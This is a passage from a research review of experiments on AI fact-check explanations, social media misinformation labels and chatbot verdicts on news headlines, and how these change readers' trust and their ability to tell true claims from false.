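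The study gives much better evidence about attitudes. Crowd workers who saw written explanations found the system more understandable, useful and trustworthy than those who saw only its rating. These opinions don't show whether the explanations made readers more accurate.

On the two stories that the AI rated wrongly, accuracy fell in both groups after they saw its output, though journalists followed it much less than crowd workers did. Schmitt and colleagues attribute overreliance especially to the written explanations, but their analysis of these two stories combines the three versions, so the bare rating may have misled people just as much. The result does suggest that a reader's own knowledge offers some protection. The researchers had deliberately put the AI's errors on stories that were clearly true or clearly false, which gave informed readers a good chance of noticing them.

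### A newer model and a different task

The most recent evidence comes from outside fact-checking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars in German online listings from June 2026 were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on each listing's photographs, specifications and price. Each participant saw 16 listings, which the researchers chose so that the advice matched the judgment of three automotive experts on 75% of them. Half of the participants saw the advice with an explanation and half saw it without one.

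Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a change small enough to be chance. The data can't rule out that explanations did harm when the advice was wrong, because the confidence interval includes anything from a fall of about eight percentage points in the rejection of wrong advice to a rise of about four.

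Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points, because three quarters of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Even the most accurate group, which also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, judged 66.9% of prices correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

Judging a car's price differs from judging a claim, because most people have no strong feelings about the value of a stranger's car but may resist or welcome a verdict on a political claim. Even so, the study found a similar result, with a much newer model than the others used and a cleaner comparison than Kim and colleagues made.

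### Whether the reader can check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a reason why explanations so often fail to produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A person who is less accurate than the AI can achieve this only by rejecting some of its wrong answers while keeping most of its right ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. Other explanations tend to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right, which improves their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are but can worsen them when it is less accurate.

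An explanation can be true, relevant and well written and still not let readers verify the verdict. A list of supporting facts doesn't help them verify it if they would have to look up each one, and an LLM can usually produce such a list for either answer. Giving the populations of Brazil and South America makes verification easier, because a reader who trusts the two figures can calculate Brazil's share and ignore the model's conclusion.

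Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make a verdict easier to check. Readers have limited time and may reasonably accept a verdict unchecked if confirming it would take ten minutes and a mistake would do them little harm. An explanation that cuts the ten minutes to ten seconds changes that decision, but one that takes as much work to check as the original claim does not.

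If an addition to the bare verdict helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, it should raise acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. The table below gives both changes in percentage points and the difference between them. The figures for Kim and colleagues are averaged over the other feature they varied.

| What was added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
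|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +8.8 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| Explanation (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | +4.7 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | +4.0 | −7.9 | +11.9 |

The difference for explanations is about two points in both experiments, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The difference for sources is almost 12 points, which is too large to attribute to chance. Explanations mostly raised agreement, while sources helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

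This fits the argument about verification well. The car explanations described the model's interpretation of photographs and specifications that participants could already see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Fok and Weld on this point and suggests that its explanations didn't help because they added no evidence about the car. Theta's explanations contained new facts, but readers couldn't confirm them without opening a source. Fewer people accepted the wrong answer when an explanation contradicted itself, which gave them a way to check it.

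Readers may also mistake an AI's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of this kind. In the main experiment they were not, because the researchers chose the answer first and then asked ChatGPT to justify it. Danry and colleagues' comparison of false verdicts with and without reasons also offers evidence on how persuasive such justifications are.

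The effort of checking explains only some of the results. Opening a link and reading a page takes effort, and in about three quarters of cases participants didn't do it, as one would expect from people who earned a flat $3.75 however many questions they got right. But the contradiction about skin and lungs took almost no effort to check. Easy checks may fail because readers don't know there is anything to look for, in which case a tool would have to point out the conflict, as Kim and colleagues propose. None of these three experiments varied the effort of checking while holding everything else constant, so they support the effort explanation only indirectly.

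An explanation that only raises agreement can still be useful when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and explanations change acceptance as much as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Readers would then accept about 83 more right verdicts and about three more wrong ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who knew the AI was right 95% of the time would already accept more of its bare verdicts.

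## Misinformation labels with and without explanations

Research on social media labels addresses a similar question to research on AI verdict explanations, because a label is a verdict of "false" or "misleading" attached to a post. The label research is older, since Facebook began flagging disputed stories in 2016, years before most people had asked a chatbot whether something was true. Some labels give only the verdict, while others add an explanation. In most experiments, the added explanation has had a small effect on belief, and its effect on trust in the label depends on its content.

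Researchers use "explanation" for different kinds of text. Some explanations give reasons why the claim is false, while others describe how a fact-checker or an AI system produced the label. Some experiments change only the name of whoever issued the warning. Readers can compare reasons about the claim with what they already know or can look up. A description of the process may help them decide how much to trust the labels in general, but it is usually the same on every post, so it can't help them spot a particular label that is wrong.

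### What bare flags do

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research and found that labels generally reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, by amounts that depend on the label and the content. The effects are often modest. For example, *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that a "False" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.23 standard deviations. According to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, "rated false" works better than "disputed", and labels shown immediately after a post seem to work better than those shown before or alongside it.

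Some experiments have found that labels have little or no effect. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) tested warning flags with Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria and estimated effects very close to zero. *Examining the effectiveness of social media warning labels* reports that two Twitter labels had no direct effect on how credible people found a false post about immigration or on whether they intended to share it.

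Nobody seems to have pooled the experiments that compare misinformation labels with and without explanations. The closest evidence is about corrections in general, and it is mixed. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which more detailed debunking messages worked better, and a 2021 study in which the style of a correction, including the depth of its explanation, made little difference.

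### Reasons why the claim is false

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. For the other groups, every misleading post came with a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a community note, which is a short text by X users on why the post is misleading. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted each fact-check. The table puts their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

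| Added to misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check | Rise in how misleading those posts seemed | Fall in how misleading the other posts seemed | Average of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

(The last three columns are changes from the group that saw no fact-checks. The researchers call the average "overall discernment". Discernment as defined earlier would change by twice as much.)

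On misleading posts, notes outperformed expert flags by 2.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. However, flags reassured readers more about the other posts, so overall discernment differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The gain in trust was somewhat larger, at 4.8 points in the researchers' statistical model.

Notes also differ from flags in that they usually supply missing context and avoid a verdict of true or false, as Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. The main experiment therefore compared notes that gave reasons but no clear verdict with flags that gave only a verdict. In a further experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues showed some participants the notes alone and others the notes with an explicit community flag. Combining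 the two experiments, they estimated that adding reasons to a community flag raises trust in it by 5.4 points and overall discernment by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.0). The gain is small, but this estimate comes closer than any other result on labels to isolating what reasons add to a flag.

Explanatory notes helped most when readers had no political motive to reject the post. When misleading posts favored their own side, Trump supporters rated them 4.5 points more misleading with a note than with an expert flag, and Biden supporters rated them 2.4 points more misleading. Notes also led both groups to rate politically neutral posts about 4.5 points more misleading. Notes did no better than flags on posts that favored the other side, probably because readers already dismissed those posts.

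In an experiment reported in *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, Mena (2025) similarly found that explanations made warning labels more effective against misinformation that seemed credible. The explanations also helped people remember which fact-checking source was behind the label. Explanations may be worth the extra reading mainly for claims that sound plausible, since a label alone may be enough for claims readers already doubt.

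One experiment suggests that explanations have a much larger advantage over labels alone. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner surveyed 2,000 Americans about false COVID-19 claims, including Donald Trump's claim that the United States had tested more than every other country combined. According to *Fact checks, not false tags, counter COVID-19 misinformation* (2022), a Cornell University news release, tagging this claim as false didn't change belief in it and made people more likely to share it. People who saw a journalistic fact-check, with a rebuttal and links to more information, were much less likely to believe the claim.

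That result concerns one claim, and a full fact-check differs from a tag in length and links as well as in the reasons it gives. The rise in sharing may not hold generally either. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* describes the same research as finding no significant effect of the tag on accuracy ratings or sharing.

Barman and Colan (2023), in *Does Explanation Matter?*, found that adding explanations to misinformation flags did not reduce belief in false headlines and may have increased it. Each of their 348 American participants rated ten COVID-19 headlines: three true, two false with no flag, two false with a bare flag, and three false with a flag and an explanation from a fact-checking website. Participants trusted the explained flags more than the bare ones, but they rated the false headlines with explanations as slightly more accurate than those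 with bare flags (p = 0.049). They were about equally unwilling to share either kind.

The different formats appeared on different headlines, so the explained headlines may have been more believable to begin with. This makes the small difference in accuracy ratings weak evidence that explanations backfire. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that adding context to flags can improve judgments of accuracy, since the study provides no evidence of an improvement over a bare flag. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, however, summarizes an experiment by Kirchner and Reuter in which explaining why a post had a disinformation label increased the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

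Drolsbach and colleagues also used unusually good explanations, because they selected notes that X users with diverse viewpoints had rated helpful. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that only about 135,000 of the 1.5 million notes written by January 2025 had a "helpful" rating. They cite an average wait of 15.5 hours before a note reaches the required level of agreement, by which time many people will have seen the post without it. Evidence is inconsistent on whether notes slow misinformation. One team first estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, but later found no effect on engagement.

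### How the label was produced

Epstein and colleagues tested explanations of the labeling process. They asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no labels. A second group saw a warning on each false headline. The researchers attributed these warnings to a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. A third group's warnings also described how that system worked.

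Without labels, people were 0.27 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Labels without explanations widened this gap by 0.14 points, and labels with explanations widened it by 0.22. Both effects are statistically significant, but the difference between them is not (p = 0.11). The paper describes the explanation as roughly doubling the effect of the warning, although 0.22 is only about 60% larger than 0.14.

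Explanations also didn't seem to make the warnings themselves more persuasive. Assuming the statistical model uses false headlines as its baseline, as is common, both kinds of label reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 0.16 points. The difference came from the true headlines, which had no labels. Willingness to share those fell by 0.02 points when the false headlines had bare labels and rose by 0.06 when the labels included explanations.

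This was a narrow test, because both labeled groups read a description of how the system worked before they saw any headlines. The explained labels then repeated that description on each false headline. Many participants seem not to have noticed the difference. When asked afterwards, people who had seen labels without explanations were more likely to report seeing a label with an explanation than one without. A comparison with readers who knew nothing about the system might have shown a larger effect.

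*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that explaining how an AI system arrived at its misinformation warnings didn't raise reported trust in them (p = 0.33) and could even lower it. Across three experiments, 2,692 people rated the accuracy of 24 COVID-19 news items. Every fake item carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the scores the AI had supposedly given to the item's content, source and user comments.

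In the first experiment, where longer bars meant "more credible", the charts had no significant effect on belief in fake news, but people who saw them rated real news as less accurate. The researchers suggest that participants applied the chart's criteria to items without warnings and suspected the AI of missing some fakes. Two of the real items came from CNN, which some readers distrust. In the second experiment, red charts that showed how false each factor was lowered accuracy ratings of fake news from 3.17 to 2.89 on a seven-point scale. But ratings of real news also fell slightly, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the charts helped people tell real news from fake.

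People who saw charts trusted the AI less than people who saw only the warning in all three experiments. In the first, average trust was 5.23 out of 7 with charts and 5.51 without them. The lower trust may have been warranted, because the researchers made up the scores and at least one factor on every fake item scored as fairly credible. Readers therefore saw an AI dispute a story while it seemed to rate, for example, the story's source as credible. The experiments also understate what a warning alone lacks, because the fake items came with user comments that debunked them, so even people without charts saw someone contradict the claim.

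Explanations that gave reasons about the claim raised trust in the label in both studies that measured this effect, by Drolsbach and colleagues and by Barman and Colan. Explanations that described the checking process left trust unchanged or lowered it. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the kind of explanation caused this pattern. A plausible reason for it is that readers can find a reason convincing without knowing anything about the checker, while a description of an unfamiliar AI system may give them new things to doubt.

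### Who issued the warning

A warning's source could affect belief even if the rest of the label is the same. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested this in May 2023 with 2,049 regular Facebook or Twitter users. Participants rated how much they trusted eight posts, four of them false. The false posts carried either no warning or a warning from AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform, depending on the participant's group.

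All four warnings lowered trust in false posts. Warnings from AI had the largest effect, at 0.43 standard deviations, and warnings from the platform had the smallest, at 0.27. But after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between AI and the other sources was no longer statistically significant. The warnings had smaller effects on sharing, partly because few participants wanted to share the posts at all, and warnings from other users had no reliable effect on sharing.

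The source of a warning made more difference among people who distrusted news organizations than it did on average. For them, AI warnings had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice that of warnings from fact-checkers (0.21) or other users (0.20), and warnings from the platform had no significant effect. People who trusted news organizations responded about equally to every source. Perhaps readers who see fact-checkers as part of the news media regard AI as more independent.

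An earlier experiment, by Yaqub and colleagues in 2020, found the opposite ranking. Warnings from AI were among the least effective at discouraging people from sharing false headlines, and warnings from fact-checkers were among the most effective. The results may differ because the public was more familiar with AI by 2023. The rankings also come from different measures. Yaqub and colleagues measured willingness to share, and Horne found no significant differences between sources on that measure.

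When people do the fact-checking, who they are seems to matter less than whether they give reasons. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that people generally trust professional fact-checkers more than community ones. But in the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, this preference amounted to about one point on the 100-point scale after adjustment, while giving reasons added about five.

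### What labels do to posts without them

Readers may assume that a post without a warning has passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. In their 2020 experiments, warnings reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them but increased belief in false headlines without them. The effect weakened when the researchers also marked some verified headlines as true. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* quotes their concern that warnings on "blatantly false content" could make more insidious misinformation seem more accurate.

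Drolsbach and colleagues found the same kind of response. When misleading posts carried flags, participants rated the other posts about 5 points less misleading than people who saw no flags did. That was an improvement in this experiment because all the unflagged posts were accurate. On a real platform, many misleading posts have no flag, and readers who assume that unflagged posts are accurate would be more likely to believe them.

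This changes the comparison between notes and flags. Suppose that a misleading post without a label gained as much credibility as the accurate posts did in the experiment. If *s* is the share of misleading posts that carry a label, expert flags would reduce belief in misleading posts on average only when

7.1*s* > 5.2(1 − *s*), or *s* > 0.42

For community notes, the condition is

9.6*s* > 3.2(1 − *s*), or *s* > 0.25

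Both thresholds are probably too high, since readers would presumably infer less from a missing label if labels were rare. But they show how the experiment's measure of overall discernment could favor flags. Reassuring readers about everything without a label raises the flags' score, but it helps readers only if the labels cover nearly all misleading posts. With partial coverage, notes would have a larger advantage than the 0.3 points in the table.

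Notes may reassure readers less than formal flags because a note looks like a comment on one post, whereas a flag suggests that someone is screening every post. The further experiment fits this explanation, because participants rated the accurate posts 1.4 points less misleading when Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit flag to the notes.

People's confidence in the AI checker also seems to affect how much they believe posts without warnings. In their last experiment, Seo and colleagues told participants at one stage that the AI was fairly reliable and at another that it would probably make many mistakes. Participants rated the accuracy of real news, which had no warnings, at 5.68 when they believed the AI was reliable and 5.35 when they didn't. Their ratings of fake news, which had warnings, barely changed (2.14 and 2.16).

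The implied truth effect may also have led Barman and Colan to overestimate how much flags reduce belief. Their participants saw flagged and unflagged false headlines in the same feed, so the missing flags may have made the unflagged headlines seem more accurate, which would widen the gap in belief between the two. Comparing the flagged headlines with those seen by a separate group that saw no flags would have avoided this problem.

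### When the label is wrong

A mistaken warning can make people disbelieve something true, a form of overreliance called the tainted truth effect. Drolsbach and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that invalid warnings may lead people to discard authentic content. A 2019 study by Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misinformation, not attached to any particular headline, lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

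Wrong labels could be common if platforms automate labeling. Augenstein and colleagues note that AI moderation tools often flag harmless posts. Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken flags when most posts are true. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false. An AI system that catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would produce 450 right flags and 475 wrong ones, so more than half of its warnings would be on true posts. A "false" label can also be partly wrong, because warning labels don't account for misinformation that is only partly false (Chuai, Lenzini and Sergeeva, 2025).

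The experiments comparing explained labels with bare flags provide almost no evidence about labels wrongly put on accurate content. Drolsbach and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues, Barman and Colan, Seo and colleagues, and Horne (in the experiment on warning sources) labeled only misleading or false content. Seo and colleagues told some participants to expect mistakes but never put a warning on a real story. An earlier experiment by Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) may be an exception, since Epstein and colleagues describe it as testing a fact-checker warning with less than perfect accuracy.

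Researchers wanted to know whether labels reduce belief in misinformation, and Epstein and colleagues deliberately studied a perfectly accurate system so that the results wouldn't depend on any one system's errors. But agreeing with a label was always the right answer in these experiments, so they can't measure how often readers accept wrong labels. An explanation would improve accuracy in such an experiment whether it helped people reason about the claim or merely made them more compliant.

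Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that accepting more of the machine's recommendations was equivalent to better discernment in their experiment, but that explanations should in general lead people to trust a system as much as its performance warrants. They also cite a 2019 study by Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, who used an algorithm that made errors. Explanations made people in that study more likely to switch their answers to match the algorithm's, but not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues added reasons to an AI's answers, acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount.

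The gains from explained labels therefore aren't evidence against overreliance. If explanations make correct labels 5 points more persuasive, they might do the same for wrong labels, or have a smaller effect if readers can see that the reasons are flawed. The same uncertainty applies to Horne's finding about people who distrust news organizations. They respond more strongly to AI warnings, which is useful when the AI is right, but they might respond just as strongly when it mistakenly flags an accurate story.

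Human-written notes also go through checks that an LLM's explanation may skip before it reaches readers. Someone explaining why a post is false has to look for evidence and may discover that the post is true. On X, other users then rate the note, and most notes never appear. Results from such carefully selected notes are therefore a reasonable guide to how much good explanations help people, but much less so to the effect of fluent, wrong ones. DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment is more informative about that effect, because the chatbot's mistakes included calling true headlines false.

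## AI fact checks of news headlines that are right, wrong or undecided

Experiments on misinformation labels have nearly always put the label on a false post, so readers were right to believe the label. Two experiments with chatbots used whatever verdicts the AI produced, including its mistakes. In 2023, ChatGPT's fact checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. In 2026, a newer model with web search was right far more often. Its verdicts substantially changed people's trust in headlines, even when the verdicts were wrong.

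### ChatGPT's checks in 2023

DeVerna and colleagues took 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true, and asked ChatGPT in January 2023 whether each was likely to be true. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and couldn't search the web. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was undecided on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was undecided on 13.

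The true headlines came mostly from August and September 2022, and ChatGPT had little information about events after 2021. Many of the false ones came from satire sites, so it could reject them as absurd. One was about Donald Trump threatening to sue the Founding Fathers, and ChatGPT responded that they were dead. But it also rejected a true report that Digital World Acquisition Corp wanted to delay a merger with Trump's media firm, partly because it had no information about the company. A chatbot that searches the web would make fewer such mistakes, though it may still make them about very recent news.

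The 2,159 American participants said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact check under every headline, some could click to see ChatGPT's check, and some saw checks written by people.

Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's checks than in the no-help group. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. The table shows the effect for each verdict.

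| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True, undecided | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| False, undecided | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |

(Changes are in percentage points from the no-help group. They adjust for age and education, so they differ slightly from the unadjusted figures below.)

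Without the adjustment, belief fell by 12.75 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called false, an instance of the tainted truth effect, and rose by 9.12 points for false headlines on which ChatGPT was undecided. These are the two clear effects on belief, and together they lowered discernment by about 3.4 points when weighted by the number of headlines in each row. A small rise in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false lowered discernment by another 2.6 points. Small rises in belief in the other true headlines raised it by 1.5 points, which leaves the overall fall of 4.5.

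Belief rose slightly in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly judged false, but DeVerna and colleagues leave this out of their main findings because their unadjusted tests didn't confirm it. Even if the rise was due to chance, the correct verdicts produced no measurable drop in belief, so ChatGPT's success at spotting false headlines was little use to the people reading its checks.

Sharing followed a different pattern. People became 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed, and 9.77 points more willing to share false ones it was undecided about. These effects roughly cancelled out, and sharing discernment fell by only 0.4 points. All five estimates in the last column are positive, so a check may make a headline seem more worth sharing whatever the verdict.

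### People who chose to see the check

Participants who could choose to open a fact check did so for slightly more than half of the headlines. They believed false headlines that ChatGPT had called false 29 points more often when they opened the check than when they left it closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines whose checks they had opened.

Participants chose which checks to open, so these gaps don't measure the effect of reading them. Someone who already believes a headline may open the check to confirm it or to see whether the AI gets it wrong. About half of the participants opened nearly all of the checks and the rest opened only a few, and these two groups may differ in other ways.

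The results from the randomized groups make it implausible that opening a check greatly increased belief in false headlines. If opening a check raised belief by 29 points, belief across the whole optional group should have risen by about 15 points, because people in that group opened about half of the checks. The estimated rise was 0.5 points. People who had to see every check read the same text, and their belief in the 18 headlines rose by only 2.9 points.

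Data from X would have the same problem if researchers compared people who ask a chatbot about a post with people who don't. Wack and Warren note that some users tag Grok to mock the post's author. Their AI coder classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question.

### Human checks of the same headlines

Human-written checks raised belief discernment by 18 points and sharing discernment by 9. This doesn't establish that readers trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the researchers told these participants only that they would see fact-checking information, not who had written it. People in the other groups knew that their checks came from ChatGPT, which the survey had introduced as "not perfect".

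The human checks were right about all 40 headlines and ChatGPT's were right about 21, but this difference in accuracy probably explains only part of the gap. ChatGPT's correct "true" verdicts raised belief by 4.8 points, and its correct "false" verdicts also raised it, by 2.9. If ChatGPT had been right about every headline and its verdicts had had the same effects, discernment would have risen by about 1.9 points (4.8 − 2.9), compared with 18 for the human checks. This estimate is rough because ChatGPT confirmed only three headlines, and people without help already believed those more than the other true ones.

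Wording may explain much of the rest. Each human check began with whether the claim was true or false, followed by whether the publisher was trustworthy. ChatGPT's verdicts were harder to find. It began one answer that the researchers classified as "true" with "It is possible that President Biden has made statements" and later advised readers to verify the information. The three researchers who classified the answers didn't always agree, so participants probably interpreted some of them differently too. ChatGPT also had less information, because the researchers left the publisher's name out of their question.

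The comparison isn't fully randomized either. DeVerna and colleagues added the human checks in 2024 at reviewers' request, a year after collecting the other data, and recruitment may have changed in that time. In the sharing groups, 60% of the people who saw human checks failed an attention check, compared with 50% of those who saw no checks, and the analysis excluded everyone who failed.

Nearly all of the benefit came from true headlines, where human checks raised belief by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm true claims. Wack and Warren cite research that found "true" or "mostly true" verdicts in 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. X's rules don't let a community note appear on a post to confirm it. For this experiment, one of the researchers had to write the confirmations. The 18-point gain is therefore evidence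 that clear and correct checks can help, but people rarely see such checks from human fact-checkers.

### A chatbot with web search in 2026

He and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-5.1 that searched the web and answered questions in real time. Its answers began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and gave reasons in under 300 words. They nearly always cited at least three sources, including a fact-checking site where possible. A left-leaning version searched left-leaning news outlets and took a liberal perspective, while a right-leaning version searched right-leaning outlets and took a conservative one.

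In the first of two studies, 412 Americans used both the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot. In the second, 293 people chose one version. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from the previous six months, asked the chatbot about each headline at least once, and then rated their trust again. The left-leaning version correctly judged 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, compared with 80–86% and 85–91% for the right-leaning version.

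The table gives the average change in trust on the five-point scale, with the first study's result before the second's.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly confirmed one. Trust also fell slightly more when the chatbot wrongly called a headline false than when it correctly did so. People trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their ratings had further to fall, and the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that they found the wrong verdicts more convincing.

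Participants showed some resistance when the chatbot wrongly called a false headline "True". These verdicts raised trust in the headline by about half as much as correct "True" verdicts did in the first study, and by a quarter as much in the second. Starting levels of trust can't explain this, because false headlines started lower and had more room to rise. Participants may have had their own reasons to doubt these headlines, or the chatbot may have found weaker evidence for them.

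The chatbot's mistakes weren't randomly assigned. The headlines it got wrong may have been ambiguous or poorly reported, and people might react differently to a mistake about a clear-cut story. Also, no group rated headlines twice without using the chatbot, so part of each change could come from reconsidering the headline or guessing what the researchers wanted. But a second rating alone is unlikely to explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

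For true headlines, the effects of right and wrong verdicts were nearly equal in size. Ignoring undecided verdicts, a chatbot therefore raises trust on average only if it is right more than about half the time. The 2026 chatbot easily met that standard. ChatGPT in 2023 didn't, because it gave definite verdicts on seven true headlines and was right on only three.

### Undecided verdicts

Undecided verdicts are common in everyday use. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered questions about and declined to judge another 2%.

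Undecided verdicts affected trust in true headlines differently in the two headline experiments. In the first 2026 study, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two thirds as much as a wrong "False" did. In the second study, trust in true headlines rose slightly. Trust in false headlines fell in both, although not all of the changes after undecided verdicts were significant. In a 2023 study, by contrast, belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT's verdict was undecided.

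The wording may explain some of this. "Unverifiable" at the top of an answer sounds like a criticism of the headline, whereas ChatGPT's undecided answers often discussed how the headline could be true. One false headline said a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this, which made the story sound more plausible. But the 2023 result comes from two headlines, both favorable to Democrats. Many of ChatGPT's undecided answers about true headlines also began with "It is possible", and belief in those headlines barely changed.

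Forcing the AI to choose between "true" and "false" would have been worse in 2023. When DeVerna and colleagues later did this with GPT-3.5, it called 13 of the 20 true headlines false. If those verdicts had had the effects shown in the 2023 table, average belief in true headlines would have fallen by about 6 points instead of the actual 0.9. An undecided answer does less harm than a wrong guess, provided that readers don't take it to mean "false".

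Readers on X who treated it that way would often be mistaken. Wack and Warren used a second AI system, Perplexity, to check a sample of posts that Grok had given a mixed verdict. Of the 167 claims Perplexity could resolve, it judged 100 to be accurate.

### Political match between the chatbot and the reader

The chatbot's politics had little effect on how people responded to its fact checks, although He and colleagues expected that people might dismiss a chatbot from the other political side. It made no measurable difference to how much trust people lost in false headlines. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the reader's politics, but the researchers call this difference negligible.

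The match mattered more when the headline itself was far from the reader's politics. In the first study's statistical model, each additional step of perceived political distance from the chatbot, on a seven-point scale, changes the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051*d*

where *d* is the distance between the reader and the headline. At *d* = 4, each step reduces the gain by about 0.1. Someone who saw the chatbot as four steps away would gain about 0.4 points less trust than someone who saw it as sharing their politics. Few readers are in such an extreme position. When the researchers compared groups of readers directly, the only clear difference was between chatbots that seemed moderately distant and those that seemed very distant, on headlines that were themselves distant.

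This was a fairly mild test of political mismatch. Both versions usually reached the right verdict and drew on fact-checking sites, so they differed mainly in their other sources and their phrasing. The researchers never described either version as liberal or conservative, but they listed outlets such as The Guardian or Breitbart, and most participants worked out the political leaning. When given a choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the version that matched their politics.

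An explicit accusation of bias has a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, about an economic misconception they held. The conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, for people who first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The people who read this message also wrote more and argued more.

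The study tested economic misconceptions rather than news headlines, and ChatGPT was instructed to persuade. But the study randomized what people believed about the AI's politics, and the warning weakened ChatGPT's influence without removing it. A chatbot's public reputation could therefore matter more than the slant of its answers. An experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* is consistent with this. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity as the source produced no such difference.

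### AI and human fact-checkers on X

That experiment, with 1,592 Americans, also found that AI fact checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. This comparison is rough because the studies use different claims and participants, but it is much more favorable to AI than the 2023 result. A post on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw simulated posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. It concludes that AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement. This result is about engagement rather than belief, but it fits Horne's finding that people who distrust news organizations respond relatively strongly to warnings from AI.

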